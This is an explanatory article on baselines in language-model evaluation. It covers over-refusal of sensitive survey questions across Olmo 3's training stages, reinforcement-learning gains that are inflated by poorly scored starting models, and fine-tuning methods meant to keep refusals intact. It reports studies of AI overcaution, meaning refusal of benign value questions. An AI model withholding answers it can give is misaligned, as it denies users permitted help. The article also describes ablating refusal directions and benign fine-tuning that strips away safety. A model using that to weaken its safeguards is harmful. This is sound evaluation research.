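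In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) apply the approach to excessive refusal. They gave 26 models survey questions about values in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. Of these, 29 were on sensitive subjects that safety training often targets, such as gender equality and religious tolerance, and 47 were on benign subjects, such as the importance of family. The table follows the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through its training. The last column shows how closely the model's answers to the sensitive questions match the average human answer, excluding questions it refused. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

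| Olmo 3 32B checkpoint | Refusal of sensitive questions | Change from previous stage, in points | Change from pretrained model, in points | Match with survey, when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 20.5% | – | – | 0.477 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 9.3% | −11.2 | −11.2 | 0.599 |
| After preference optimisation | 18.6% | +9.3 | −1.9 | 0.670 |
| After reinforcement learning | 35.7% | +17.1 | +15.2 | 0.667 |

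The changes given here are calculated from the published refusal rates. Preference optimisation doubles the refusal rate from the previous stage but leaves it slightly below the pretrained model's. Zahraei and colleagues describe refusal as rising from the pretrained model onwards, but in their figures it first falls by more than half. The pretrained model's 20.5% is probably not refusal in the usual sense, since the judge counted any reply that declined to give a value on the survey's scale as a refusal, and a model without assistant training may fail to give one for many reasons.

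Zahraei and colleagues compare each model's refusals of sensitive questions with its refusals of benign ones, to separate caution about sensitive subjects from a general tendency not to answer. Their "safety tax" is the refusal rate on sensitive questions minus the rate on benign ones. It measures excessive caution, whereas Huang and colleagues use the same name for lost accuracy, so the two numbers are not comparable. In the Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 model families, the tax defined by Zahraei and colleagues rises from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimisation and again to reinforcement learning. Subtracting one stage's tax from the next stage's shows how much more the refusal rate rose on sensitive questions than on benign ones.

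Zahraei and colleagues argue that the later stages make models withhold knowledge more than they erase it. When a model refused a sensitive question, they looked at the probabilities it had assigned to the possible survey answers just before it wrote the refusal. These hidden answers matched the human surveys slightly better than the answers models gave to other sensitive questions (0.718 against 0.690). They call this pattern the "alignment veto". It held for 19 of 23 models with alignment training, but the average gap disappeared on a wider set of 222 sensitive questions. In a separate test, they could move a model's refusal rate from 0% to 100% by strengthening or weakening a single direction in its internal activity, which supports the idea that refusal can hide an answer without destroying it. Most tests of the safety tax on reasoning count refusals as wrong answers, so their accuracy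 scores can't distinguish withheld knowledge from erased knowledge.

Averaging over training stages hides most of the difference between them. The instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of sensitive questions and 12.4% of benign ones, a gap of 11.5 points. Across all 26 models, including the pretrained and partly trained checkpoints, the average gap was 7.3 points. If each model has equal weight, the nine earlier checkpoints must average about −0.6 points, so practically all of the measured gap comes from the 17 instruction-tuned models. Human reviewers also found that 27% of a sample of 500 responses labeled as refusals contained an answer, and correcting for such errors lowered the average gap over all 26 models from 7.3 to 6.2 points.

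## Reinforcement learning gains measured from an underscored starting model

Researchers can choose the right starting checkpoint and still report the wrong effect if they measure its score badly. Suppose a model can solve 64% of a test's problems but scores 49% because it handles the answer format poorly. Any training that fixes the format will seem to add 15 points of ability. Several widely read 2025 papers on reinforcement learning for mathematics may have reported gains of this kind.

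These papers build on a method in which a program checks the model's final answers and rewards the correct ones. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced this check with much worse signals. One rewarded solutions at random, another rewarded only wrong answers, and a third rewarded any solution that put its final answer in a box, as the prompt required. In the first release of their results, training with random rewards raised the MATH500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a pretrained model specialised in mathematics, by 21.4 percentage points, while rewards for correct answers raised it by 28.8 points. The full paper gives 29.1 points for correct answers.

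### Seven papers and their starting scores

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven such papers in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025). They compared the score each paper reported for its starting model with the developer's official score or with a standardised score from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025). Most of the papers reported a starting score that was far too low, and in several the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when properly tested.

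The table shows MATH500 scores for four untrained models, including those from a second paper in the group, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

| Untrained model | Shao and colleagues | Wang, Yang and colleagues | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 51.0% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2% | 36.0% | 51.7% |
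| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | – | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 3.3% |

The first three models score 13 to 23 points higher in the standardised test. In the last row all three teams' scores agree, but all three, including the standardised score, probably underestimate what the model can do. Wang, Yang and colleagues raised that model's score from 3.2% to 43.6% by training it on a single problem, which can hardly have taught it enough mathematics to explain the gain.

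Wang, Yang and colleagues' headline result was that training on one problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 36.0% to 73.6%, a gain of 37.6 points. Measured from the standardised starting score of 51.7%, the gain is 21.9 points.

In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for being confident in its own answers. Qwen2.5-3B improved from 67.3% to 79.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 0.2% to 71.1%, and Zhao and colleagues describe its original output as repetitive. Baobao Algorithm Notes' *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, a summary of the re-examination, reports that the starting model matches or beats the trained one when it sees a few worked examples first. It also reports that the starting model in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, another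 of the seven papers, overtook the trained one on GSM8K once it could answer in the usual boxed format.

### The same gains from a higher start

Shao and colleagues' results can be recalculated from two other starting scores. One is the standardised 64.3%. The other is 68.8%, which the untrained model scored in their own experiments when they put a passage of Latin filler text before each problem, a rise of 19.4 points. The last three columns are in percentage points, and the last two are recalculated from the published scores.

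| Reward | MATH500 after training | Gain from 49.4% | Gain from 64.3% | Gain from 68.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.5% | +29.1 | +14.2 | +9.7 |
| Model's own majority answer | 76.5% | +27.1 | +12.2 | +7.7 |
| Wrong answers | 73.5% | +24.1 | +9.2 | +4.7 |
| Random | 70.8% | +21.4 | +6.5 | +2.0 |
| Boxed answer | 63.2% | +13.8 | −1.1 | −5.6 |

Random rewards produce 74% of the gain from correct rewards when measured from the original starting score, which is why the result was so surprising. The share falls to 46% from the standardised start and 21% from the highest start, where a gain of 2 points, or ten problems, is within the noise. The highest start, 68.8%, is a generous baseline, though, because it is the best score from five prompts on the test itself, and Shao and colleagues found that other random text did not always help.

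The model trained on correct rewards scores 7.7 points higher than the one trained on random rewards in every column of the table. This gap doesn't depend on the starting score, because the model trained on random rewards is a matched control.

Correcting only the starting score could also be unfair, since a better test setup might raise the trained model's score just as much. The re-examination can't rule this out, because it compares published scores and does not retest the trained models. But Shao and colleagues have some evidence against it from repeating the training with different prompts. Three prompts with starting scores of 49.4%, 55.8% and 63.2% led to similar final scores, so most of the initial difference between them was gone by the end of training.

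Some gains remain when the starting model is scored properly. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested three published models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning. The models scored 76.5% to 79.4% on MATH500, 12 to 15 points above the starting model. Reinforcement learning helped less when the starting model had already learned to reason from a stronger model's solutions. Most of the methods applied to a 1.5-billion-parameter model of that kind brought no significant improvement.

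### What lowered the starting scores

Shao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five prompts, and its score ranged from 49.4%, with its developer's default prompt, to 68.8%. The model scored 64.4% when it was made to begin with "Let's solve this using Python", although it had no way to run the code. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models do best with a prompt about mathematics and their chat template (the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's), while some pretrained models may do better with no template. Giving the starting model and the trained model the same prompt is therefore not always fair.

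A grading program may miss a correct answer that is not in the expected place. Wang, Yang and colleagues checked for this by having a second model look for the correct answer anywhere in the response. This check scored the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at 35.8%, against 36.0% from the grading program, so the program was not missing many correct answers. The Qwen model often failed to reach an answer. About 40% of its responses ended in repetition, and only 60% contained a boxed answer, compared with 97% after 60 training steps.

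Missing answers do not explain everything either, because the filler text somehow improved the answers themselves. The grading program could read an answer in 78.9% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses with the default prompt and 84.1% with the filler text. If unreadable responses always scored zero, the published rates imply that accuracy among the readable ones was 63% with the default prompt and 82% with the filler text.

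**Sampling temperature** controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word, and at zero the model always takes the likeliest one. Hochlehnert and colleagues varied it from 0 to 1 for nine models and saw accuracy change by up to 15 points. Changing top-p, a related setting that excludes the least likely words, moved accuracy by up to 8 points. Zhao and colleagues tested at temperature zero throughout, and Wang, Yang and colleagues did so on MATH500. In one experiment by Wang, Yang and colleagues, 20 steps of training that rewarded only more varied output raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.0% to 63.4%. They suspect that this mostly repaired the format. A higher temperature also makes output more varied, so raising it might have produced part of the gain without training.

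Hochlehnert and colleagues found that tighter limits on response length lowered accuracy, especially on problems that need long solutions. The limits in use ranged from 3,000 tokens for some models to 32,768 for others.

**Few-shot examples.** Worked examples in the prompt show a model what an answer should look like. Wang, Yang and colleagues put their single training problem in the prompt, with a solution the model had written. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 51.0% to 75.4%, while training on the same problem raised it to 79.2%. Training therefore gains 28.2 points over the bare prompt but only 3.8 over the prompt with the example. The untrained model with the example also beat the trained model on three of the six benchmarks. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, training still scored 13.8 points higher than prompting with the example. The choice of example matters a great deal,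 since the four official Qwen examples raised the larger model's score only to 59.2%.

Chandak and colleagues concede that comparing a trained model tested without examples to an untrained one given examples is not fully fair. They argue that training said to improve reasoning should at least help more than putting a few examples in the prompt, which requires no training.

Smaller differences between the two tests can add to the error. The training software that Wang, Yang and colleagues used saved models at a higher numerical precision than the downloaded original. The untrained model scored 39.6% when saved this way and 36.0% as downloaded, and they used the lower score as the baseline. They also saved the model every 20 steps during training and reported the version with the best benchmark average, which gave the trained model many chances to score high by luck, compared with one for the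 starting model. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the same model's score on AIME24 could differ by up to 8 points when run on different computers.

Two of the teams have addressed the problem. Wang, Yang and colleagues devote an appendix to how much of their gain is "format correction". When they rewarded any readable answer, right or wrong, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 65.0%, compared with 73.6% on the same 1,209 problems when they rewarded only correct answers. About three quarters of the 37.6-point gain therefore required no information about which answers were right. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the Spurious Rewards team, acknowledges that different prompts may lead papers to report different baselines, but says the main results hold across several prompts. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues add that large gains from random rewards on Qwen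 models may "not reflect genuine capability improvements".

### Old habits and leaked test questions

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so any real gain must come from something the model could already do. Shao and colleagues point to the model's tendency to write Python code while reasoning. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its answers, and those answers were correct much more often than the rest. After training on random rewards, it wrote code in more than 90% of its answers.

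The training algorithm seems to strengthen such habits by itself. It uses clipping, which limits how far a single update can change the probability of a word. With random rewards, pushes in opposite directions should cancel out on average, but clipping leaves a small net push towards whatever the model already favours. Shao and colleagues found no average gain without clipping. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues saw a similar bias in a much simpler setting, where the algorithm chose between two equally good options and drifted towards the one that was more likely at the start. Strengthening habits that are not useful does not help, and random or wrong rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse.

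Another explanation is that the models had seen the test questions during pretraining. On AIME24, training with random rewards raised scores by 10.2 points, but such gains largely vanished on AIME25, whose questions are newer than the models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in this field to contaminated test data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) searches for the layers that switch a model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. To find leaked questions, it selects those the model answered incorrectly before training and correctly afterwards. If the starting score is too low, this selection will also include questions the model could have solved with a better prompt.

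Contamination probably does not fully explain the surprising gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training data that its authors believe does not overlap with Qwen2.5-Math's, and its 2026 conference version models how spurious rewards can help even without contamination. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, link the conflicting results to model–task alignment, roughly how good the starting model already is at the task. An accurate starting score is therefore even more important, because it also helps predict where the surprising gains will appear.

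### How a low start can hide a loss

A low starting score exaggerated a gain in the mathematics papers, and the same mistake can hide a loss in a safety report. Suppose a model scores 50 on a reasoning test before safety training and 52 afterwards, so the developer reports no loss of ability. But suppose also that the starting model scores 60 when properly prompted, while the finished model can do no better than 52 because safety training already taught it the format. The safety tax is then 8 points, which the low starting score hid.

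There may be a real case in the work on the safety tax. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 77.1% on MATH500 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored only 19.2% in Xie and colleagues' tests. With the higher score, its average over Xie and colleagues' four benchmarks would be about 54.7%, and the model they had safety-trained on rewritten refusals would be 6 points behind it instead of 8.5 points ahead. (This is a recalculation that changes one score and leaves the others alone. The safety-trained model might also do better in the other test setup.)

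Safety scores can suffer in the same way, for example if a judge marks a badly prompted model's incoherent text as unsafe.

### Chat templates and changes inside the model

Some researchers look for the effects of alignment training inside the model instead of in its answers. They record its activations, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt, and subtract the pretrained model's activations from those of the aligned model. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, points out that the aligned model usually reads the prompt in a chat template while the pretrained model reads plain text, so the difference includes the effects of both the template and alignment.

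Nakamura used 200 harmful requests and three pairs of models to measure how many independent directions are needed to account for 95% of the change. Without a matched template, this number was 2.0 to 3.9 times too high. It describes how many dimensions the change has, which is different from how large the change is.

Matching the template corrects this number but does not isolate the part of the change that concerns safety, because alignment also changes how a model processes harmless prompts. For that, Nakamura uses a difference-in-differences, which takes four steps:

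1. Put the harmful requests in the same chat template for both models, and subtract the pretrained model's activations from the aligned model's.
2. Do the same for 200 harmless questions.
3. Average the differences for the harmless questions. This estimates the change that has nothing to do with harmful content.
4. Subtract that average from each of the differences for the harmful requests.

Nakamura then compared the main direction of the remaining change with the "refusal direction". Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction in 2024 by subtracting an aligned model's average activations on harmless prompts from its average activations on harmful ones. In the last three columns, 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are unrelated. The first column of numbers is calculated from Nakamura's published ratios.

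| Model pair | Directions, template unmatched | Directions, template matched | Match with refusal direction, unmatched | Match, same template | Match, difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46 | 12 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 34 | 17 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34 | 16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

Part of this improvement is built into the arithmetic. On average, the result of the four steps equals

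(aligned, harmful − aligned, harmless) − (pretrained, harmful − pretrained, harmless)

and the first bracket is the refusal direction itself. A high match is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. A separate test is more convincing. Nakamura removed the three main directions found with matched templates and counted refusals of new harmful requests. Refusals fell from 99% to 0% in Gemma, from 96% to 54% in Qwen and from 97% to 80% in Llama, while removing three random directions changed them by 3 points at most.

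The method assumes that, apart from its effect on safety, alignment changes how the model processes harmful and harmless prompts by the same amount. The matched template also contains markers that the pretrained model was never trained to use, so some of the measured difference may come from that model processing them poorly.

### Equal practice before the test

Searching for the best prompt for each model is laborious, and there is no way to know when the search is over. An alternative, called train-before-test, is to briefly fine-tune both models on the same examples of the type of task before scoring them, so that familiarity with the task no longer favours one of them. The idea comes from Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, who argued in 2024 that models' different amounts of training on the test task distort comparisons between them.

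*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) replaces the practice examples with reinforcement learning that needs no separate training data. Before this training, models ranked differently on GSM8K and MathQA, two mathematics tests that should measure much the same ability. Afterwards, the rankings agreed much more closely. The paper also checks the method on held-out questions, because the models might just have adapted to the test.

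Equal practice would suit the reinforcement learning papers well. A model rewarded only for readable answers has had practice with the format but no information about correctness. With that model as the control, correct rewards add 15.3 points for Shao and colleagues' Qwen2.5-Math-7B instead of 29.1, and 8.6 points for Wang, Yang and colleagues' Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B instead of 37.6. (Both smaller figures are recalculated from the published scores.)

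The remedy assumes that practice teaches the format without teaching much of the ability under test, which is doubtful if the practice is long or very close to the test. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* that reinforcement learning on a benchmark's training questions raised scores nearly as much as training on the test questions. The remedy also assumes that the same practice brings both models close to their best. A model that learns the format more slowly will still score below its ability. Shao and colleagues found that similar practice, which rewarded a model for matching its own majority answers, helped Qwen models but often did not help others.

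Practice can also change the safety property that researchers want to measure. Kaplan's control model refused fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning on correct medical answers, and a few rounds of mathematics practice might weaken refusals too. Researchers can avoid this by giving the practice only to copies of the models, then measuring ability on the copies and safety on the originals, which are the models people will use.

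## A safety-preserving fine-tuning method, with and without an ordinary fine-tuning control

Developers often fine-tune a finished assistant for a particular job, which can weaken its refusals even when the training data are harmless. Several research groups have designed fine-tuning methods meant to prevent this. To judge such a method, researchers can compare the result with the assistant before fine-tuning, or with a copy that had ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, tested SafeLoRA, a widely cited method, and published the scores needed for both comparisons. In one experiment, SafeLoRA lowered harmfulness by 20.4 percentage points compared with the original assistant, but by only 1.9 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

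### The finding from 2023

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two assistants with a single pass through ordinary datasets. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains questions about images. They then sent each model 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that received a 5.

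| Model | Training data | Harmfulness before | Harmfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting checkpoint is the right baseline here because the question is whether fine-tuning changed the model at all. Qi and colleagues measured it carefully by testing the original model with each dataset's own system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message), which is why GPT-3.5 Turbo has two starting rates.

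Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, but more passes through the data did not necessarily do so. All five starting rates were close to the minimum, so these models had almost no room to become safer.

### How LoRA and SafeLoRA work

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights unchanged. For each chosen layer, it trains two thin matrices, A and B, and adds their product ABᵀ to the layer's weights. A 4,096 × 4,096 layer has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, LoRA trains 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers for that layer, less than 1% as many.

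SafeLoRA edits this update once training is over. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, describe a procedure that needs no extra data or training and treats each layer separately:

1. Subtract the pretrained model's weights from the assistant's weights. The difference, V, contains everything that post-training changed, including the safety training.
2. Multiply the LoRA update by VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ measures the overall size of V. The result emphasises the part of the update that lies along the directions in which post-training moved the weights.
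3. Measure how similar the new update is to the original one in direction.
4. If the similarity is below a chosen threshold, use the new update. Otherwise keep the original.

Hsu and colleagues hypothesize that updates with low similarity pull the model away from its alignment and cause the loss of safety. They found a good balance by changing about 11% of the layers in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 35% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

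The multiplication changes the size of the update as well as its direction, so the benefit might come only from the smaller size. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) controls for this and reports that, against the deliberate attacks in its experiment, shrinking the update by the same amount restored safety as well as a SafeLoRA-style projection did.

Hsu and colleagues' own results look very different depending on the baseline. They counted an answer as harmful if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals. By this measure, 3.0% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers were harmful before fine-tuning, 86.7% after ordinary LoRA on Alpaca, and 6.7% with SafeLoRA. SafeLoRA is 80 percentage points better than ordinary LoRA and 3.6 points worse than no fine-tuning. The 86.7% probably exaggerates the damage, because GPT-4 gave the same answers an average score of 2.25 on the scale from 1 to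 5, which means that at most 31% of them can have scored a 5.

With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SafeLoRA had much less of an increase to prevent. Ordinary LoRA on Alpaca raised the rate by only about 3 points at a suitable learning rate, and Hsu and colleagues left this model out of their Alpaca comparison. After training on harmless dialogue summaries, the model's rate was 7.3% with LoRA and 7.0% with SafeLoRA, a difference of one answer in 330.

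### SafeLoRA's effect from two baselines

Vishnubhotla and colleagues started from four instruction-tuned models, two from the Llama 3 family (with 1 and 8 billion parameters) and two from Qwen-3 (with 4 and 8 billion). They fine-tuned them on five harmless datasets. Alpaca has no standard test of ability, but the other four have answers that a program can check:

- GSM8K has school mathematics problems with written solutions.
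- Science10k has science questions with reasoning before the answer.
- ARC has school science questions that take a single letter as the answer.
- BoolQ has true-or-false questions about a short passage.

For each model and dataset, they trained LoRA with four combinations of rank and target layers and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes, which gives 20 checkpoints. They tested the checkpoints on 1,840 unsafe prompts, with Meta's Llama Guard 3 as the judge. They reported the most accurate LoRA checkpoint, and for SafeLoRA they reported both the least harmful checkpoint and the most accurate one.

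The table uses the least harmful SafeLoRA checkpoint. The last two columns are recalculated from the published rates, in percentage points.

| Model and dataset | Start | LoRA | SafeLoRA | SafeLoRA − start | SafeLoRA − LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-4B, GSM8K | 27.0% | 8.5% | 6.6% | −20.4 | −1.9 |
| Qwen-4B, Science10k | 27.0% | 14.2% | 8.3% | −18.7 | −5.8 |
| Llama-1B, GSM8K | 9.4% | 11.2% | 5.7% | −3.7 | −5.5 |
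| Llama-1B, BoolQ | 9.4% | 17.1% | 12.8% | +3.4 | −4.4 |
| Qwen-8B, Science10k | 6.8% | 5.7% | 6.6% | −0.2 | +0.9 |

Qwen-4B became much safer after ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues do not claim to know why. This improvement, the control − start term in the identity, makes up 91% of the drop that a comparison with the starting model would credit to SafeLoRA.

For Llama-1B on BoolQ, the SafeLoRA model is more harmful than the original assistant but less harmful than the ordinary LoRA fine-tune, so whether SafeLoRA appears to improve or reduce safety depends on the baseline. The comparison with LoRA is the useful one for a developer who must fine-tune to get the new ability. If not fine-tuning is also an option, the developer needs to know that SafeLoRA did not fully preserve the assistant's safety.

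SafeLoRA's least harmful checkpoint is safer than the starting model in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and checkable dataset, and safer than ordinary LoRA in 15. In four combinations, the direction of the effect depends on which baseline is used.

Results follow the same pattern for SaLoRA, a related method that is meant to preserve the model's internal activations on safety prompts. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model refused 82% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 95% after ordinary LoRA on harmless data and 99% with SaLoRA. SaLoRA's gain is 17 points over the starting model but 4 points over ordinary fine-tuning.

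### Matching the models on ability

A fine-tuning method can preserve safety by barely changing the model, so a fair comparison also has to check how much each model learned. Llama-8B on GSM8K shows how much this matters:

| Checkpoint | Accuracy | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 45.9% | 5.1% |
| LoRA, most accurate | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| SafeLoRA, least harmful | 49.7% | 2.5% |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate | 67.8% | 3.2% |

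LoRA added 22.5 points of accuracy, while the least harmful SafeLoRA checkpoint added only 3.8, giving up about 83% of the gain. (The shares in this part are recalculated from the published scores.) On these numbers, SafeLoRA looks like a poor choice for making a model better at mathematics.

That comparison is unfair to SafeLoRA, though, because Vishnubhotla and colleagues picked the SafeLoRA checkpoint for low harmfulness and the LoRA checkpoint for high accuracy. The most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint kept 97% of LoRA's accuracy gain and was 3.7 points less harmful than the LoRA checkpoint, which is 85% of the reduction that the least harmful SafeLoRA checkpoint achieved. Most of the apparent trade-off therefore came from how they selected the checkpoints.

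Choosing the most accurate checkpoint for both methods does not always help SafeLoRA. For Llama-1B on BoolQ, the harmfulness rate was then 17.12% for SafeLoRA and 17.14% for LoRA, so SafeLoRA's benefit falls from 4.4 points to 0.02. For Qwen-4B on GSM8K, the benefit falls from 1.9 points to 1.5, with a rough 95% interval, ignoring pairing, of −0.2 to 3.2. SafeLoRA was still more accurate there, answering 79.1% of the mathematics problems correctly, compared with 72.8% for LoRA.

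With the most accurate checkpoint from each method, SafeLoRA is at least one point less harmful than LoRA in 10 of the 16 combinations, a much weaker result than 15 out of 16. It is at least one point more harmful in four, and in the other two the methods differ by less than one point.

Part of the difference may be luck. The lowest of 20 noisy scores tends to be lower than that checkpoint's true rate. At a harmfulness rate of 7%, the standard error on 1,840 prompts is about 0.6 points. If all 20 checkpoints were equally harmful and their errors were independent, the lowest score would be about 1.1 points too low on average. The real bias is probably smaller, since the checkpoints share prompts and many of their errors. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the checkpoint on one set of prompts and reporting its score on another.

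The published results also lack a LoRA checkpoint picked for low harmfulness, which would be the natural comparison for SafeLoRA's least harmful one. A plot of harmfulness against accuracy for every checkpoint of both methods would be even better, because readers could then compare the methods at whatever accuracy they need.

Some of the starting accuracies may be too low, as in the reinforcement learning papers. Llama-1B started below chance on both ARC (19.3%, when guessing would give about 25%) and BoolQ (42.1%, when guessing would give about 50%). Vishnubhotla and colleagues acknowledge that differences in answer format may have led them to underestimate performance. If the starting accuracies are too low, LoRA's gain is overstated, and the share of it that SafeLoRA gives up looks smaller than it is.

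### Single-letter answers judged unsafe

After fine-tuning on ARC, some models answered almost every prompt, including the unsafe ones, with a single letter. Llama Guard marked many of these answers as unsafe. Qwen-4B's harmfulness rate rose from 27.0% to 48.7%, even though a single letter gives no harmful help. Llama Guard also marked a Llama-8B model fine-tuned on BoolQ as unsafe for answering "FALSE" when asked how to destroy the evidence of a murder. Vishnubhotla and colleagues think Llama Guard misjudges such exchanges because they are too unlike its training data.

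In this case, ordinary fine-tuning is a misleading baseline. SafeLoRA's least harmful checkpoint for Qwen-4B on ARC had a harmfulness rate of 4.5%, 44.3 points below LoRA's. But SafeLoRA also reduced incoherent output, so an unknown part of that difference comes from the judge seeing more readable sentences. Compared with the original model, the rate fell by 22.5 points. This comparison avoids the worst of the problem because the original model writes normal answers.

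To find affected checkpoints, Vishnubhotla and colleagues used GPT-2, an old language model, to measure the perplexity of each checkpoint's outputs. Perplexity is high when the model assigns a text low probability. Qwen-4B checkpoints with higher perplexity tended to have higher harmfulness rates. The researchers recommend always reporting perplexity next to safety scores. They also suggest rewriting the unsafe prompts in the format of the fine-tuning task, for example as multiple-choice questions, which would be closer to how people will use the model.

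Another remedy is to give incoherent answers their own category. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives its judge a "gibberish" label and a separate one for gibberish with harmful elements. This is better than counting every incoherent answer as safe, which would raise a model's safety score when it loses the ability to reply, much as VibeThinker's unfinished answers could inflate its score. Checking answers against a list of refusal phrases doesn't help, because a single-letter answer contains no refusal and would count as harmful.

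### When test prompts or judges disagree

The 1,840 prompts come from four sources: 700 from BeaverTails-Eval, 500 from BeaverTails-Intent, 440 from SORRY-Bench and 200 from the unsafe half of XSTest. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, Llama-8B's harmfulness rate was well below its starting rate on SORRY-Bench but above it on BeaverTails-Intent, so the two benchmarks would lead to opposite conclusions if each were used alone. Pooling the prompts gives a single result, but it depends mostly on the two BeaverTails sets, which supply 65% of the prompts.

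Different judges can also give different results. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared Llama Guard's judgments of models fine-tuned on Alpaca with those of SORRY-Bench's own evaluator, which checks whether the model complied with the request. Compliance was generally more common than harmfulness, because a model can answer an unsafe request harmlessly. The two measures matched more closely in larger models. For Llama-1B, they often moved in opposite directions, with harmfulness falling between the first and fifth passes while compliance rose overall.

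### How well the measurements repeat

Safety scores vary from run to run, even with the same prompts and judge. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and Dolly with five random seeds, saving a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. They also trained Llama on its own answers, for a total of 150 checkpoints. Harmfulness rose substantially in every case where the training answers were human-written, though the starting models may have been pretrained models.

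They also tested individual models five times each at a sampling temperature of 0.7. The fine-tuned models' scores generally varied more than the original models', so most of the uncertainty in a before-and-after comparison may come from the "after" score. One fine-tuned Llama refused a request to insult Asian students in one run and wrote xenophobic abuse in another. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made the Llama models more harmful on average but had no clear effect on Mistral.

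*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a larger set of repeated runs, in which three seeds of the same model and dataset differed in compliance with harmful requests by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. The 1.9-point difference between SafeLoRA and LoRA for Qwen-4B is well below that median. Vishnubhotla and colleagues varied LoRA's rank and layers but not the other training settings, so their results do not show whether such a small difference would hold with a new seed.

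Findings also vary between research groups' setups. Fraser and colleagues found that harmfulness rose or stayed high with more passes, whereas Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that it usually rose in the first pass or two and then fell. The learning rate was ten times higher in the later study, which may be part of the reason. *CSULoRA* (2026) reports that after deliberately harmful fine-tuning, SafeLoRA's harmfulness rate was 62.1% on one model, slightly worse than ordinary LoRA's 60.6%, but only 4.0% on another. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) reports that its attempted reproduction of SaLoRA performed worse than every other method in the comparison.

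### The same data in another language

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, used LoRA to fine-tune six small models on 1,000 harmless examples in English or one of eight other languages. Across seeds and settings, they tested more than 350 models. They measured how often each model complied with SORRY-Bench requests in English and in the language it was fine-tuned on.

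The English-trained model can serve as a matched control for the effect of language, because the examples are the same apart from translation. The table shows compliance with English requests. The last two columns are in percentage points, recalculated from the published rates.

| Model | Start | Trained in English | Trained in Hindi | Hindi − start | Hindi − English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 76.8% | +46.6 | +11.3 |
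| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 50.5% | +16.0 | +12.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 36.5% | −46.7 | −33.3 |

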